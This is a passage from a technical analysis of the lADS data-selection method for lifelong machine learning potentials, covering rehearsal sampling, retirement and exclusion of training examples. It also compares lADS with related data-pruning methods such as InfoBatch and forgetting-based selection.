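which is the same as sampling in proportion to the loss plus a constant, g·m/(1 − g). Katharopoulos and Fleuret's upper limit for such a constant, half the average loss, corresponds to a rehearsal share of 1/3. At the cap of 2/3, the constant is twice the average loss.

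The rehearsal share also affects what the model learns, because lADS averages the losses in the subsample without correction weights. With squared errors, pure loss sampling minimises the fourth power of the error, and a rehearsal share above zero mixes this objective with the ordinary one, the second power. More rehearsal therefore reduces the influence of a few very large errors, which may come from incorrect data.

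In the earlier case of 900 old examples with a loss of 0.01 each and 100 newer ones with a loss of 1 each, giving 2/3 of the draws to rehearsal raises the old examples' share of all draws from 8% to 69%, because rehearsal almost never picks the newer ones.

These formulas leave out the rule that an example can enter each step at most once, so real sampling is more even than they suggest. If the subsample is a tenth of the pool, no example can appear more than ten times as often as the average one, however large its loss.

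### How the share moves

lADS starts with a rehearsal share of 0, so the loss draw fills the whole subsample. After each step it compares the mean loss with the value from the step before. If the mean has risen, the share goes up by 1/30, and if it has fallen, the share goes down by 1/30. It always stays between 0 and 2/3, which allows 21 different values. With 774 structures per step, one move shifts about 26 places from one draw to the other.

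The idea is that a rising loss may mean the model is forgetting, and more rehearsal should counter this. While the loss is falling, places in the training step are more useful for examples the model fits poorly.

The share depends only on whether the loss rises or falls, so a tenfold jump in the loss raises it by the same amount as a tiny increase. Going from zero to the cap takes 20 more rises than falls. Early in training, when the loss mostly falls, the share should stay near zero. Once the loss levels off, rises and falls become about equally common. If they were equally likely at every step, independently of earlier steps, the share would vary over its whole range and average 1/3.

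The 2023 version measures the mean loss on the subsample it has just trained on. But the share affects which examples are in that subsample, so this loss partly reflects the last change in the share.

We can test this by supposing that the network stops changing, so the five old losses stay fixed. A place filled by the loss draw has an expected loss of 1.03, and one filled by the rehearsal draw has an expected loss of 0.31, so each increase of 1/30 in the share lowers the expected mean of the subsample by 0.024. The rule then lowers the share, which raises the mean, and the share goes back up. Apart from random variation in the draws, the share alternates between two neighbouring values.

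The same thing can happen when the model really is forgetting. Suppose all five losses grow by 2% per step, which doubles them in 35 steps. At a share of 0.4, the expected mean loss of the subsample is 0.744. If the share rises to 0.433, the new mix of examples alone would lower the mean to 0.720, and the 2% growth raises it only to 0.734. Because the mean has still fallen, the rule reduces the share. In this example, the losses would have to grow by more than about 3% per step for the share to keep rising.

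New data also disturb the 2023 signal. When a batch of untrained examples arrives, they fill the loss draw and the mean loss of the subsample jumps. The share then rises by 1/30, although the model may not have forgotten anything. As the model learns the new examples, the mean falls step by step and so does the share, which can happen just when the old examples are most at risk.

In the 2025 version, Eckhoff and Reiher replaced the signal. After each step, lADS records the new losses and averages the last-known losses of all examples, including those it has retired as redundant but excluding those it has discarded as inconsistent. Only the records for the latest subsample change, so the mean moves only when the losses of those examples differ from their own earlier values, and changing the mix of examples no longer affects it. In the test with 2% growth, every example would show a higher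 loss when lADS draws it again, and the share would rise at each step until it reached the cap.

Keeping retired examples in the mean matters for the same reason. They have low losses, so dropping them would raise the mean, and therefore the share, even if no loss had changed.

The 2025 version keeps separate means for the energy and force losses and lowers the share only if neither mean has risen, which favours rehearsal. If the two means moved independently and each rose half the time, at least one would rise in three steps out of four. The share would then stay close to the cap and average about 0.65. In practice, energy and force errors tend to move together, so the average on a plateau is probably between 1/3 and 0.65.

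The new signal adds up absolute changes in the loss, so a small relative improvement on harder examples can still hide a large relative increase on well fitted ones. Suppose a subsample has 16 old, well fitted examples whose losses have doubled from 0.01 to 0.02, and 16 harder ones whose losses have dropped from 1 to 0.95. The old examples add 0.16 to the total and the harder ones subtract 0.8, so the mean and the share both fall.

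Eckhoff and Reiher compare lADS as a whole with random selection, so their results do not show how much the changing share contributes. A fixed share, such as one half, might do nearly as well.

### The 2025 changes to the draw

The 2023 version merges an example's energy and force errors into one loss, using a fixed weight for each. The 2025 version treats them separately. Eckhoff and Reiher (2025), in *Lifelong Machine Learning Potentials for Chemical Reaction Network Explorations*, the journal version of the work, describe the same scheme. lADS divides each energy loss by the largest energy loss and each force loss by the largest force loss. It also sets a floor, so that neither ratio can be lower than the mean loss divided by the largest loss. With a_i for the energy ratio and b_i for the force ratio, it combines them as

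P_i = √(a_i · b_i).

In the loss draw, each example's weight is P_i times its two selection factors, one for energy and one for forces. The rehearsal draw uses 1 − P_i in place of P_i.

Suppose the mean is a tenth of the maximum for both energies and forces. A structure that is worst on both has P = 1, and one that the model fits well on both has P = 0.1. A structure with the largest force error and no energy error has P = √0.1, or about 0.32. Without the floor, any structure with no energy error would have P = 0, and the loss draw would never pick it, however large its force error was.

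The floor also limits the damage from outdated losses, because it gives every example with a recorded loss at least the loss-draw weight of an average one, before the selection factors are applied.

Several smaller changes also affect the draw. In the 2025 version, M is the largest loss among the examples still in use, whereas the 2023 pseudocode uses the largest of all recorded losses. A single excluded outlier could therefore distort the 2023 draw for the rest of the run. In the worked step, if an excluded example with a loss of 15 stayed on record, the new example's probability for the first place would rise from 33% to 83%, and the probability for the example with loss 1.5 would fall from 33% to 8%.

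In the 2025 loss draw, untrained examples get a weight of at least 100, which is also the maximum for any single selection factor. If an untrained example or the worst-fitted one isn't selected in the loss draw, it now has a weight of up to 0.1 in the rehearsal draw, which gives it a realistic chance of being selected there.

The next table repeats the worked step under both versions, assuming the energy and force losses have the same values. As before, the rehearsal columns assume the loss draw picked the example with loss 1.5 and the new one.

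| Last-known loss | Loss draw, 2023 | Loss draw, 2025 | Rehearsal draw, 2023 | Rehearsal draw, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.311 | 0.265 |
| 0.2 | 0.044 | 0.004 | 0.289 | 0.265 |
| 0.4 | 0.089 | 0.004 | 0.244 | 0.265 |
| 0.8 | 0.178 | 0.005 | 0.156 | 0.206 |
| 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.010 | already drawn | already drawn |
| none (new) | 0.333 | 0.973 | already drawn | already drawn |

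The new example is now almost certain to be selected. The three old examples below the mean are equally likely to be selected in both draws, because the floor gives them the same weight.

For the pool with 900 old examples at a loss of 0.01 and 100 newer ones at 1, the old examples get these fractions of the places, if the newer examples already have recorded losses:

| Version | Rehearsal share 0 | Rehearsal share 2/3 |
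|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8% | 69% |
| 2025 | 50% | 82% |

The floor provides most of the protection at a share of zero. It also moves the balance point to 1 minus the mean of P_i, which is 0.45 instead of 0.6 for the five old losses. Because the floor can at most double the mean weight, sampling at the cap always favours high losses when the largest energy and force losses are each more than six times their means.

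The 2025 version also shrinks the subsample as lADS retires data, by taking a thirtieth of the examples still in use at each step. The 2023 version uses a fixed number of examples per step until the pool becomes smaller than that number. Suppose lADS retires 6,000 of 9,000 examples. A fixed subsample of 900 would grow from a tenth of the pool to almost a third, so the model would train on each remaining example about three times as often. If the subsample is a thirtieth of the pool, it falls from 300 examples to 100, and the model trains on each remaining example as often as before.

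This matters because lADS considers an example redundant if the model fits it well without much training on it. If the model trains on every remaining example every few steps, a good fit no longer shows that an example is redundant. Eckhoff and Reiher found that the shrinking subsample gave the best accuracy for the amount of computation. When they instead held the subsample at a fixed fraction of all the training data in one comparison, they had to change four other settings to avoid instabilities.

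Each training step in the 2025 method also uses its subsample twice. The first update trains on energies alone, which is much faster because computing forces requires an additional differentiation. The second trains on both energies and forces, and lADS takes its new losses from this second update.

### Bringing in new examples

Both versions give top priority to examples the model hasn't trained on, but the 2023 version does so only until an example's first training. The example's loss is then recorded, and lADS compares it with an average, as it does for any other example. This comparison is a problem when the model already fits the old data well.

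The 2025 lADS thresholds show what can go wrong. lADS gives an example a strike when its loss is more than about 56 times the mean, which corresponds to an error 7.5 times the typical one. It excludes the example after 15 strikes in a row. It counts an example as well fitted if its loss is below 0.81 times the mean.

Suppose 5 new examples with a loss of 1 join 995 old ones with a loss of 0.01. The mean is about 0.015, so any loss above 0.84 earns a strike. Each new example gets a strike every time the model trains on it. If its loss is still high after 15 trainings, lADS discards it as inconsistent, even though its loss is high only because it is new.

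A larger batch of new examples creates the opposite problem. If 100 new examples join 900 old ones, the mean loss rises to 0.109, and any example with a loss below 0.088 counts as well fitted. The loss on an old example could then rise from 0.01 to 0.08, and lADS would still count it as well fitted and move it closer to retirement.

To avoid both problems, Eckhoff and Reiher added an integration counter to the 2025 version. After the model trains on a new example, lADS compares the example's energy and force losses with 6.25 times the respective means, equivalent to errors 2.5 times the typical ones. If either loss is higher, lADS adds one to the example's counter and discards both losses. The example still has no recorded loss, so it keeps its maximum weight in the next loss draw.

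The missing loss also keeps the example from being excluded. The program stores it as NaN ("not a number"), and any comparison with NaN is false, so the conditions for a strike or a change in the selection factor are never met. The thresholds for the old examples do not change either, because lADS leaves examples without a recorded loss out of the means.

Integration ends when both losses are at or below the threshold, or when the counter reaches 30. From then on, lADS records the example's losses and treats it like the others. The limit of 30 keeps wrong data from holding top priority forever. But a wrong example can now collect its first strike only at its 30th training, so lADS cannot exclude it by strikes before the 44th. Without the counter, it could do so at the 15th. If a new batch contains many errors, they will take up a noticeable number of places in the training steps.

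The counter goes up only when the model trains on the example, so the number of steps needed to reach 30 trainings depends on the batch size. Suppose 100 new examples join a pool of 60,000. The subsample has about 2,000 places, and the loss draw fills at least a third of them. The new examples have a weight of 100 or more, so nearly all of them enter every step and reach 30 trainings in little more than 30 steps.

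Suppose the batch has 60,000 examples, as many as the old pool. The loss draw fills between 1,333 and 4,000 of the subsample's 4,000 places, almost entirely with new examples. At first, each new example gets a place only once every 15 to 45 steps. At that rate, 30 trainings would take between 450 and 1,350 steps, though the pace increases as other examples finish integration. Eckhoff and Reiher trained for 1,000 steps after each addition in most of their 2025 experiments.

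While a large batch is coming in, old examples enter training almost entirely through the rehearsal draw. If the share is zero when a batch of 60,000 new examples arrives, only two to four old ones still get in per step, assuming the selection factors are 1 and the largest loss is 20 times the mean. These few matter because at first only their losses can change the means that control the share. If the model has started to forget them, the share rises by 1/30 at each step and can reach the cap in 20 steps. In the test with 32 examples, gains on the new examples could hide the forgetting, but here they cannot until lADS starts recording the new examples' losses.

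A new example may still have a loss of up to about six times the mean when it finishes integration. Recording its losses tends to raise the means, which pushes the share up further, so rehearsal tends to increase as new examples join the pool.

Eckhoff and Reiher say that adjusting these probabilities integrates new data more efficiently than plain training on the new data plus a third of the old. They recommend using the counter whenever new data are added to a model that has already been trained. The counter has to be off when training starts from scratch, because there are no old losses to compare with.

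## Retiring examples that the model keeps fitting well

Each new batch of data enlarges the pool that lADS draws from. To keep the pool manageable, lADS retires examples that the model keeps fitting well and never trains on them again. It identifies these examples by their selection factors, which all start at 1.

### How the selection factor falls

After each step, lADS compares the new loss of every example in the subsample with the mean loss. It counts an example as well fitted if the error is below 0.9 of the typical error, which is the square root of the mean loss. The example's factor then shrinks, and it shrinks faster if the loss has not risen since the model last trained on the example. In the 2023 version, Eckhoff and Reiher multiply the factor by

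0.1^(1/30) = 0.926 if the loss fell or stayed the same, and by

0.1^(1/100) = 0.977 if the loss rose.

lADS retires an example when its factor falls below 0.1. The factor drops from 1 to 0.1 after 30 multiplications of the first kind or 100 of the second. If the loss rises every second time the model trains on the example, lADS retires it after 47 trainings.

A single error of 0.9 times the typical error or more immediately returns an example's factor to 1 and restarts its run of good results, even if that run had reached 29.

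A smaller factor also lengthens the gaps between trainings on the example, and these widening gaps test whether the example is redundant. With a tenth of the data in each step, the model trains on an average example every ten steps. If the other examples' factors stay at 1, the gap before the thirtieth training is about 93 steps, and all thirty trainings take about 1,130 steps. If all the factors fall together, the effect cancels and the thirty trainings take 300 steps.

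In the 2025 version, Eckhoff and Reiher shorten the run by setting the two counts to 10 and 30, which gives multipliers of 0.794 and 0.926. Each step uses a thirtieth of the pool instead of a tenth, so an example selected at the average rate still takes 300 steps to be trained on ten times.

The 2025 version also changed the mean that sets the threshold. The 2023 version used the mean loss of the current subsample, which never includes retired examples. The mean therefore rises as easy examples leave, and harder ones begin to count as well fitted. Suppose ten examples have fixed losses of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and the subsample's mean matches the pool's. The mean is 0.55 and the threshold 0.45, so the four lowest retire. The mean of the other six is 0.75, which raises the threshold to 0.61, and two more retire. The 2025 version keeps retired examples in the mean, so the threshold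 stays at 0.45 and lADS retires only the first four.

The 2025 version also lets at most 2% of the subsample retire in one step. With a pool of 60,000 and a subsample of 2,000, that is 40 examples. If more than 40 qualify, lADS retires 40 of them at random and undoes one shrinking step for the rest, which the model must fit well again before they can retire.

Limiting how many examples retire at once matters for near-copies. If a simulation produces 50 nearly identical structures, the model will fit all of them well at about the same time. Any 49 of them may be redundant, but if all 50 retire at once, none are left to keep the model accurate on that structure. When they retire a few at a time, later ones are dropped only if the model still fits them well without training on the earlier ones.

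### How much data lADS retired

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training structures | 7,740, all available from the start | 202,986, in 16 successive batches |
| Training steps | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| Retired | about 5,500 | 134,452 (66.2%) |
| Left for further training | 29% | 33.4% |

In the 2023 run, retirement began only after about 600 steps, because each example first needs several good results in a row. By the end, the fixed subsample of 774 structures was over a third of those remaining, so the model trained on each remaining structure about every third step.

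The cap mainly spreads out bursts of retirement, and it did not determine the 2025 total. lADS can retire at most 2% of a thirtieth of the pool per step, or one example in 1,500, which could remove up to 49% of the pool over the 1,000 steps after each batch. If lADS had retired examples at that rate throughout, only about 13,000 structures would have remained, but 67,725 did.

The thresholds have more influence, and Eckhoff and Reiher had to tune them. When they held the subsample at a fixed fraction of all the training data, retired or not, they lowered the threshold for a good fit from 0.9 to 0.75 of the typical error. They also made the factors shrink more slowly and lowered the cap from 2% to 1.5%. So the fraction of data that lADS treats as redundant depends partly on the settings, as it does for other methods. *OrderDP* lists as an open problem how to predict how much of a new data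 set a method can skip without losing accuracy.

### Why the optimizer matters

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Eckhoff and Reiher tried four in 2023. Plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate gave by far the largest errors, and they compared how fast the data shrank only for the other three. RPROP uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and takes longer steps while the sign stays the same. Adam scales a running average of the gradient by its recent size. CoRe, their own optimizer, combines RPROP and Adam.

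| Optimizer | Test error, energy (meV/atom) | Test error, forces (meV/Å) | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPROP | 10.0 | 205 | too fast, then unstable |
| Adam | 6.4 | 127 | slow |
| CoRe | 4.5 | 116 | in between |

Losses under Adam fluctuated from step to step, and these fluctuations reset selection factors. If an example has the same probability p of a good result each time, independently of its other results, its probability of completing a run of n results without a reset is p^n.

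| Chance of a good result each time | 30 in a row | 10 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 90% |
| 95% | 21% | 60% |
| 90% | 4% | 35% |

A little noise is therefore enough to keep most examples in training under the 2023 settings. The 2025 settings tolerate more.

RPROP had the opposite problem. Its accuracy stopped improving after about 600 steps, and most losses hardly changed after that. Examples below the threshold stayed there, and lADS soon retired them. Because the threshold is relative, a model stalled at mediocre accuracy still fits many examples better than its own average. With RPROP, lADS retired examples whose energy errors a better optimizer could probably have halved.

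Eckhoff and Reiher blame this rapid loss of data for the instability that RPROP showed after about 1,500 steps. Retirement can't explain RPROP's poor accuracy, though, because the accuracy had levelled off before retirement began.

### What happens if the model forgets a retired example

Retired examples never return to training, so the model can't use them to correct errors that appear later. The two-weight model from the first section fits example A exactly before B arrives. If A were part of a larger data set, it would pass every test and be retired. Training on B would then raise the error on A to 0.5.

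lADS wouldn't notice, either. The recorded losses of retired examples stay at their last low values. In 2025, about two thirds of the losses in the mean that controls the rehearsal share were frozen in this way by the end of the run. If the model had forgotten every retired structure, that mean would not have risen on their account.

Eckhoff and Reiher argue that the examples still in training are enough to preserve what the model learned from the retired ones. Their main evidence is that the error on held-out test structures stayed similar after each of the 16 batches, although two thirds of the training data had been removed from training by the end. They also measured the error of the averaged predictions of ten networks on all the data in each batch, including the retired structures. Any given network had retired roughly six in ten of the structures. The energy errors on the early batches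 stayed almost constant as later batches came in, and the force errors rose slightly.

This is good evidence that the model remembers most retired structures. CoRe may be partly responsible, since it keeps a small share of the most important weights fixed to reduce forgetting.

We can infer much less about rare structures from this evidence, because the errors are averages over many thousands of cases. The test set had about 22,500 structures and an energy error of 3.29 meV/atom. If the model forgot 20 unusual ones, which would correspond to about 180 in the training data, and its error on them became five times as large, the overall error would rise only to 3.32, while the ten networks differed from one another by about 0.10. The test structures are also a random tenth of each batch, so most of them probably have close neighbours in the training data.

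Rare examples need rehearsal most. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026), a study of image classifiers, cites Vitaly Feldman's argument that when data contain many rare cases, a model has to memorise them to do well on new data. Once the model has memorised a rare example, its loss is low, like that of an example with a thousand near-copies, so a rule based on loss alone can't separate the two.

The widening gaps give partial protection. If a rare example's error climbs while the model trains on other data, the higher error will reset the example's factor the next time the model trains on it. But the gaps last at most a few hundred steps, and they test the example only against data that arrive during them. A batch that arrives 5,000 steps later may disturb the model in a way that no batch did during the gaps.

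### Examples that networks never forget

Experiments in image classification support the idea that some examples protect others. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted forgetting events, which occur when a network misclassifies an image that it classified correctly the last time it trained on it. They called an image unforgettable if the network learned it at some point and never misclassified it afterwards.

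The share of images that were unforgettable in all five runs was 91.7% on MNIST, 75.3% on a version of MNIST with scrambled pixels, and 31.3% on CIFAR-10. The forgetting counts were fairly stable, with an average correlation of 89% between runs with different random seeds.

They then retrained networks from scratch without the least-forgotten images. On CIFAR-10, they could leave out 30% with no real loss of accuracy and 35% with a loss of less than 0.2 percentage points, while leaving out random images quickly made the network worse. On MNIST, they could leave out 80%.

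In another experiment, closer to continual learning, they took 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that the network had never forgotten and 5,000 that it had forgotten at least once, and trained on the two groups in turn, 20 epochs at a time. Training on the forgettable images caused very little forgetting of the unforgettable ones, but training on the unforgettable images caused severe forgetting of the others. lADS relies on this difference when it keeps the harder examples and retires the easy ones.

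Toneva and colleagues drew both groups from the same collection of images, whereas later batches in a chemical stream contain new kinds of molecules. They also counted forgetting over a whole training run before removing any examples. lADS has to decide during the run whether to retire an example, after as few as ten good results, and can't find out whether the model would have forgotten it later.

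The preliminary run takes a lot of compute, but they found ways to shorten it. The ranking of images was already very stable after 75 of 200 epochs. A ranking from a network that took two hours to train also worked for a larger one that took eight. The larger network performed almost as well when that ranking was used to remove 30% of its training data.

### Skipping easy data for a while

*InfoBatch* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) temporarily skips easy examples instead of retiring them. At the start of each epoch, it compares each example's last recorded loss with the mean loss. The model trains on every example at or above the mean and skips each example below it for that epoch with probability r, usually one half.

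When InfoBatch keeps an easy example, it multiplies the example's gradient by 1/(1 − r), which is 2 when r is one half. This is the correction weight from importance sampling again, but it can't grow large because r is fixed. For the last eighth of training, the model trains on all the data.

When easy examples are skipped with probability r = 1/2, each has about a one in a thousand chance of being skipped for ten epochs in a row. If the model starts to forget an example, its recorded loss will be updated within a few epochs, and once that loss exceeds the mean, the example is used every epoch. But skipping half the easy examples for seven eighths of the run saves at most 44% of the training passes.

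Qin and colleagues compared many methods that drop the same fraction of the data. The table gives test accuracy for some of them.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 30% dropped | CIFAR-10, 70% dropped | CIFAR-100, 30% dropped | CIFAR-100, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, permanent | 94.6% | 90.2% | 73.8% | 72.1% |
| Fewest forgetting events, permanent | 94.7% | 91.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Random, redrawn during training | 94.8% | 93.0% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
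| InfoBatch | 95.6% | 94.7% | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| All the data | 95.6% | 95.6% | 78.2% | 78.2% |

On CIFAR-100, redrawing the random selection of images during training, without using losses, did better than permanently dropping the images with the fewest forgetting events. With 30% of the images dropped, it matched the best permanent method tested, which reached 77.2%. The CIFAR-10 results are less clear, since several permanent methods beat redrawn random selection when they dropped only 30%.

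Toneva and colleagues used forgetting counts to remove 30% of CIFAR-10 with no real loss of accuracy, but the same method lost 0.9 points in Qin and colleagues' test. The two groups trained their networks differently, so it's hard to say how much harm the removal itself does.

A further test on CIFAR-100 suggests that choosing images by loss contributes little to InfoBatch's accuracy. With the rescaling and the final full epochs in place, skipping a third of the images at random gave 80.5% accuracy, compared with 80.6% for skipping low-loss images and 80.6% for using every image. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs. In a separate test on a smaller network, adding the rescaling raised accuracy from 77.5% to 78.1%. Most of the benefit seems to come from keeping every example available for later epochs and correcting for the ones skipped.

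### Permanent against temporary removal in recent work

Results from 2025 and 2026 mostly favour temporary removal. *Learning from Complexity* (2026) tested selection methods on data that vary over space and time, keeping between 10% and 70% of the training set. Methods that revise their choice during training generally did better than methods that choose once. Random selection was competitive when little data remained, as it had been for images.

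*Data Curation Through the Lens of Spectral Dynamics* (2025) proves that a fixed selection of data can speed up training for a while but can't improve the long-run rate at which the error falls. This result only partly applies to lADS, because lADS keeps changing its selection among the examples it hasn't retired.

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-dependent Early Stopping*, came closest to a reversible form of retirement. Their method stops training on an example once its loss has settled, which they measure by the second difference over three successive epochs:

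L(t) − 2L(t − 1) + L(t − 2).

If this value is close enough to zero, the example skips the backward pass. Every example still goes through the forward pass in every epoch, so an example returns to training as soon as its loss starts to change unevenly. The method skipped 10% to 50% of the backward passes without reducing accuracy. In a test on CIFAR-10, the number of settled examples was almost the same whether or not the model kept training on them, which suggests that it did not need the extra training to remember them.

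The second difference can't detect a steady rise in loss. If an example's loss goes from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3, the second difference is zero, and the example looks settled while the model is forgetting it. lADS would respond to such a rise if it hadn't already retired the example. The checks also take time. If a forward pass takes a third of a training step, skipping half the backward passes saves only a third of the total computation.

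A follow-up, *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026), uses theory to set how many quiet epochs in a row an example needs before training on it stops. Eckhoff and Reiher set the corresponding numbers in lADS, 30 and 10 good results, by hand.

*Does YOLO Really Need to See Every Training Image in Every Epoch?* (2026) uses a review schedule instead of checking every example. Its object detection method trains on only 2% of the easy images in each epoch, and up to half of these are images it hasn't used for at least ten epochs. An easy image therefore returns on average only once in 50 epochs, so the ten-epoch rule makes an image eligible for review but doesn't guarantee one. The method reviews easy images because leaving them out entirely may gradually erode what the model learned from them.

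Fixed subsets are hard to compare fairly with temporary methods. *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) compared a fixed subset with InfoBatch and another temporary method, using the same number of updates and examples per update. But the fixed subset had correct labels, while the temporary methods had machine-made labels and access to the full pool. The paper notes that the result therefore mixes the effects of selection, labels and access to data.

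These experiments all used fixed collections, where the model sees no new kinds of data after it drops an example. In a stream, the model has more chances to forget retired examples, so rechecking them should matter more. Eckhoff and Reiher did not test a version of lADS that brings examples back, and Adapt-∞, a selection method for large pretrained models, also prunes its data permanently.

Rechecking the retired structures would take little computation. If their number grew evenly during the 2025 run, evaluating all of them once after each batch would take about 1.1 million evaluations in total. Training took 26.7 million force calculations, so rechecking would add about 4% to that number, and less to the computing time because a check needs no backward pass. lADS could then return to the pool any structure whose error had risen above the threshold.

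## Telling wrong data from hard data

lADS retires examples that the model keeps fitting well. Others keep a high loss however often the model trains on them. Some of these are correct but hard, and the model needs more training on them. Others have a wrong target, so training on them does harm. Selection by loss favours both kinds and, without correction weights, also gives the wrong targets extra influence on what the model learns.

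In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) tested how wrong labels affect high-loss selection on CIFAR-10. At each step they drew a random batch of candidates and trained on the tenth with the highest losses. With clean labels, this rule reached a final accuracy of 90%, compared with 87% for training on randomly chosen images. When they switched the labels of a random tenth of the training images, the high-loss rule reached 28% and random choice 85%.

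A batch of 320 candidates with 10% wrong labels contains about 32 mislabeled images, and the rule selects 32 images. Once the model fits most of the correctly labeled images, mislabeled ones can make up nearly all of the selection. Jiang and colleagues found that the same fraction of wrong labels did little harm to Selective-Backprop, but that method trains on about a third of the images, so mislabeled ones could make up at most 30% of its selection.

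### The two exclusion rules in lADS

lADS removes an example as inconsistent in either of two ways. The first is the strike counter, which counts successive errors of more than 7.5 times the typical error. Eckhoff and Reiher set the limit at 5 strikes in a row in 2023 and at 15 in 2025. The change matters for borderline cases. If an example exceeds the threshold nine times out of ten, it has a 59% chance of being struck out in its first 5 evaluations, but only a 21% chance in its first 15.

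The second rule uses the selection factor, which rises for badly fitted examples. In the 2023 version, lADS multiplies the factor by

100^(1/150) = 1.031 if the error is more than twice the typical error, and by

100^(1/500) = 1.009 if it is between 1.2 and 2 times the typical error.

Both increases apply only if the loss has gone up since the model last trained on the example. lADS excludes the example when its factor passes 100, which takes just over 150 increases of the first kind or 500 of the second. The factor returns to 1 if the error is at most 1.2 times the typical error.

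A higher factor also makes the model train more on the example. After 75 increases of the first kind, the factor is 10, which gives the example ten times its original weight in both draws. By the time lADS stops prioritizing an example, the model has trained on it far more than on most others.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes in a row before exclusion | 5 | 15 |
| Error at which the factor starts to rise | 1.2 × typical | 2.5 × typical |
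| Error at which the second growth rate applies | 2 × typical | 4 × typical |
| Increases needed at the first rate | 500 | 100 |
| Increases needed at the second rate | 150 | 300 |

The last two rows look odd for 2025. Eckhoff and Reiher describe the second growth factor as the larger one, but the printed settings are 1.047 for the first and 1.015 for the second. With these values, an example with a moderately large error would reach the limit sooner than one with a very large error. They may have swapped the two numbers in print.

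With the separate energy and force factors of 2025, lADS excludes an example when one factor alone rises to 100 or when both rise together to about 71 each.

The factor grows only when the loss rises, which is meant to protect hard examples that the model is still learning. But a fall in loss doesn't lower the factor unless it brings the error back near the typical level. Suppose an example's loss falls in 60% of its trainings and rises in 40%, while its error stays above twice the typical error. Under the 2023 settings, lADS discards the example after about 375 trainings, even if the model has been making slow progress on it throughout.

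### Removing an excluded example's past gradients

Excluding an example does not end its influence immediately. CoRe, like Adam, moves the weights along a running average of past gradients, which still contains the example's contributions. With the 2025 settings, each update keeps about 81% of the old average and adds 19% of the new gradient. If the example was in each of the last 15 updates, its contributions have a combined weight of 0.96 in the average. Ten updates after the example is excluded, that weight is still 0.12. CoRe also sets its step sizes using a running average of squared gradients, which fades by only 1% per update, so half of the example's effect on it remains after 69 updates.

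The 2025 version of lADS subtracts the example's estimated share from both averages, a procedure that Eckhoff and Reiher call backtracking. An exact subtraction would require recording every step that used the example and its gradient at that step, which would take too much memory for a large data set. Instead, lADS reconstructs the values the selection factor took as it rose and converts each one into a selection probability. The inverse of that probability gives the likely number of steps between two trainings on the example. lADS then adds up the weights the running average gives to those steps, multiplies the sum by the example's current gradient, and subtracts the result.

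The estimate rests on four assumptions:

- The example had errors above the relevant threshold for the full number of trainings that its exclusion rule requires.
- Either its energy error or its force error was too large, but not both.
- The other examples had the same selection factors and relative losses in earlier steps as they have now, and the rehearsal share was also the same.
- The example's current gradient is close to its earlier ones.

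The last assumption is fairly safe, because recent gradients have the most weight in the average. Errors in the estimated frequency could do more harm. If lADS assumes that the example was in each of the last 15 updates, it subtracts 0.96 times the gradient. If the model actually used it in every fourth update, the correct amount is about 0.33. The excess then pushes the weights in the opposite direction, as if the model had trained to fit the example worse. (These figures ignore the extra energy-only update in each step.)

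The correction probably has little effect when subsamples are large. An example with 7.5 times the typical error has a gradient about 7.5 times the typical size, if its output is as sensitive to the weights as that of a typical example. In a subsample of 2,000, this gradient makes up less than half a percent of the summed gradient sizes, though its share of the net gradient can be larger because the other gradients partly cancel. Eckhoff and Reiher's comparisons don't isolate the correction's effect.

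### What lADS excluded

In 2023, lADS excluded 38 ± 11 structures per training run, about 0.5% of the training data. Twenty-four structures were excluded in more than half of the runs, and Eckhoff and Reiher considered these likely to be doubtful. In 2025, lADS excluded 810 ± 43 of 202,986 structures, or 0.40%. Eckhoff and Reiher took the low percentage as a sign that their quantum-chemical data were good.

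When only a few networks discard a structure, the harm is small because the final prediction is the average of ten networks. If two discard a correct structure, the other eight still train on it, and the disagreement among the ten raises the uncertainty for that structure. This safeguard is weak for the 24 structures that most networks discarded.

### From "the model can't fit it" to "it is wrong"

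Both exclusion rules are based on the inference that an example is wrong if the model persistently fits it poorly. Eckhoff and Reiher note that this inference holds "under the assumption that the model is reasonable". A network can also fail on a correct structure because its architecture can't represent the energy, its description of the atoms leaves out something relevant, or the training data contain too few similar structures.

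Agreement between runs doesn't show whether a structure is wrong or just hard. The networks started from different random weights and trained on different random splits of the data, so agreement rules out bad luck in a single run. But they all had the same architecture and used the same description of the atoms, so a correct structure that is hard for one is likely to be hard for all.

The assumption also becomes less safe as a stream grows. Force errors rose slightly over the 16 batches in the 2025 study, and Eckhoff and Reiher suggest that the fixed-size network may have been running out of capacity. A network short of capacity fits some correct structures badly, and the thresholds can't show whether a poor fit comes from the data or the model.

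In 2025, a correct structure could also look wrong because the networks trained on the difference between the density functional energy and the energy from a faster, approximate method. If the approximate method fails badly on an unusual structure, the difference is also unusual, even though the density functional calculation is right.

The rules detect disagreement with the majority. In the two-weight model, no weights fit example A (input (1, 1), target 1), example B (input (1, 0), target 0) and a third example C (input (0, 1), target 0) all at once. If the pool has 100 copies each of B and C and a single A, the weights settle close to zero and A has nearly all the error. With 100 copies each of A and B and a single C, the weights settle near (0, 1) and C has nearly all the error. Which example has the high error depends only on the number of copies, so a mistake that affects most of the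 data would lead lADS to discard the correct minority.

Large numbers of wrong examples can also go undetected, because they raise the mean that lADS compares them with. At most one example in 56 can have a loss more than 56 times the mean, so the strike rule can never apply to more than 1.8% of the data at once. Suppose 10% of the examples are wrong and have equally large losses, and the rest have losses near zero. Each wrong example then has an error only 3.2 times the typical one, which is too small for a strike, though its selection factor can still rise. If more than 16% are wrong, this ratio drops below 2.5, and the 2025 version would exclude none of them. The 2023 version is worse in this respect because it uses the mean of the current subsample. Wrong examples could fill most of the subsample, and their errors would then be typical.

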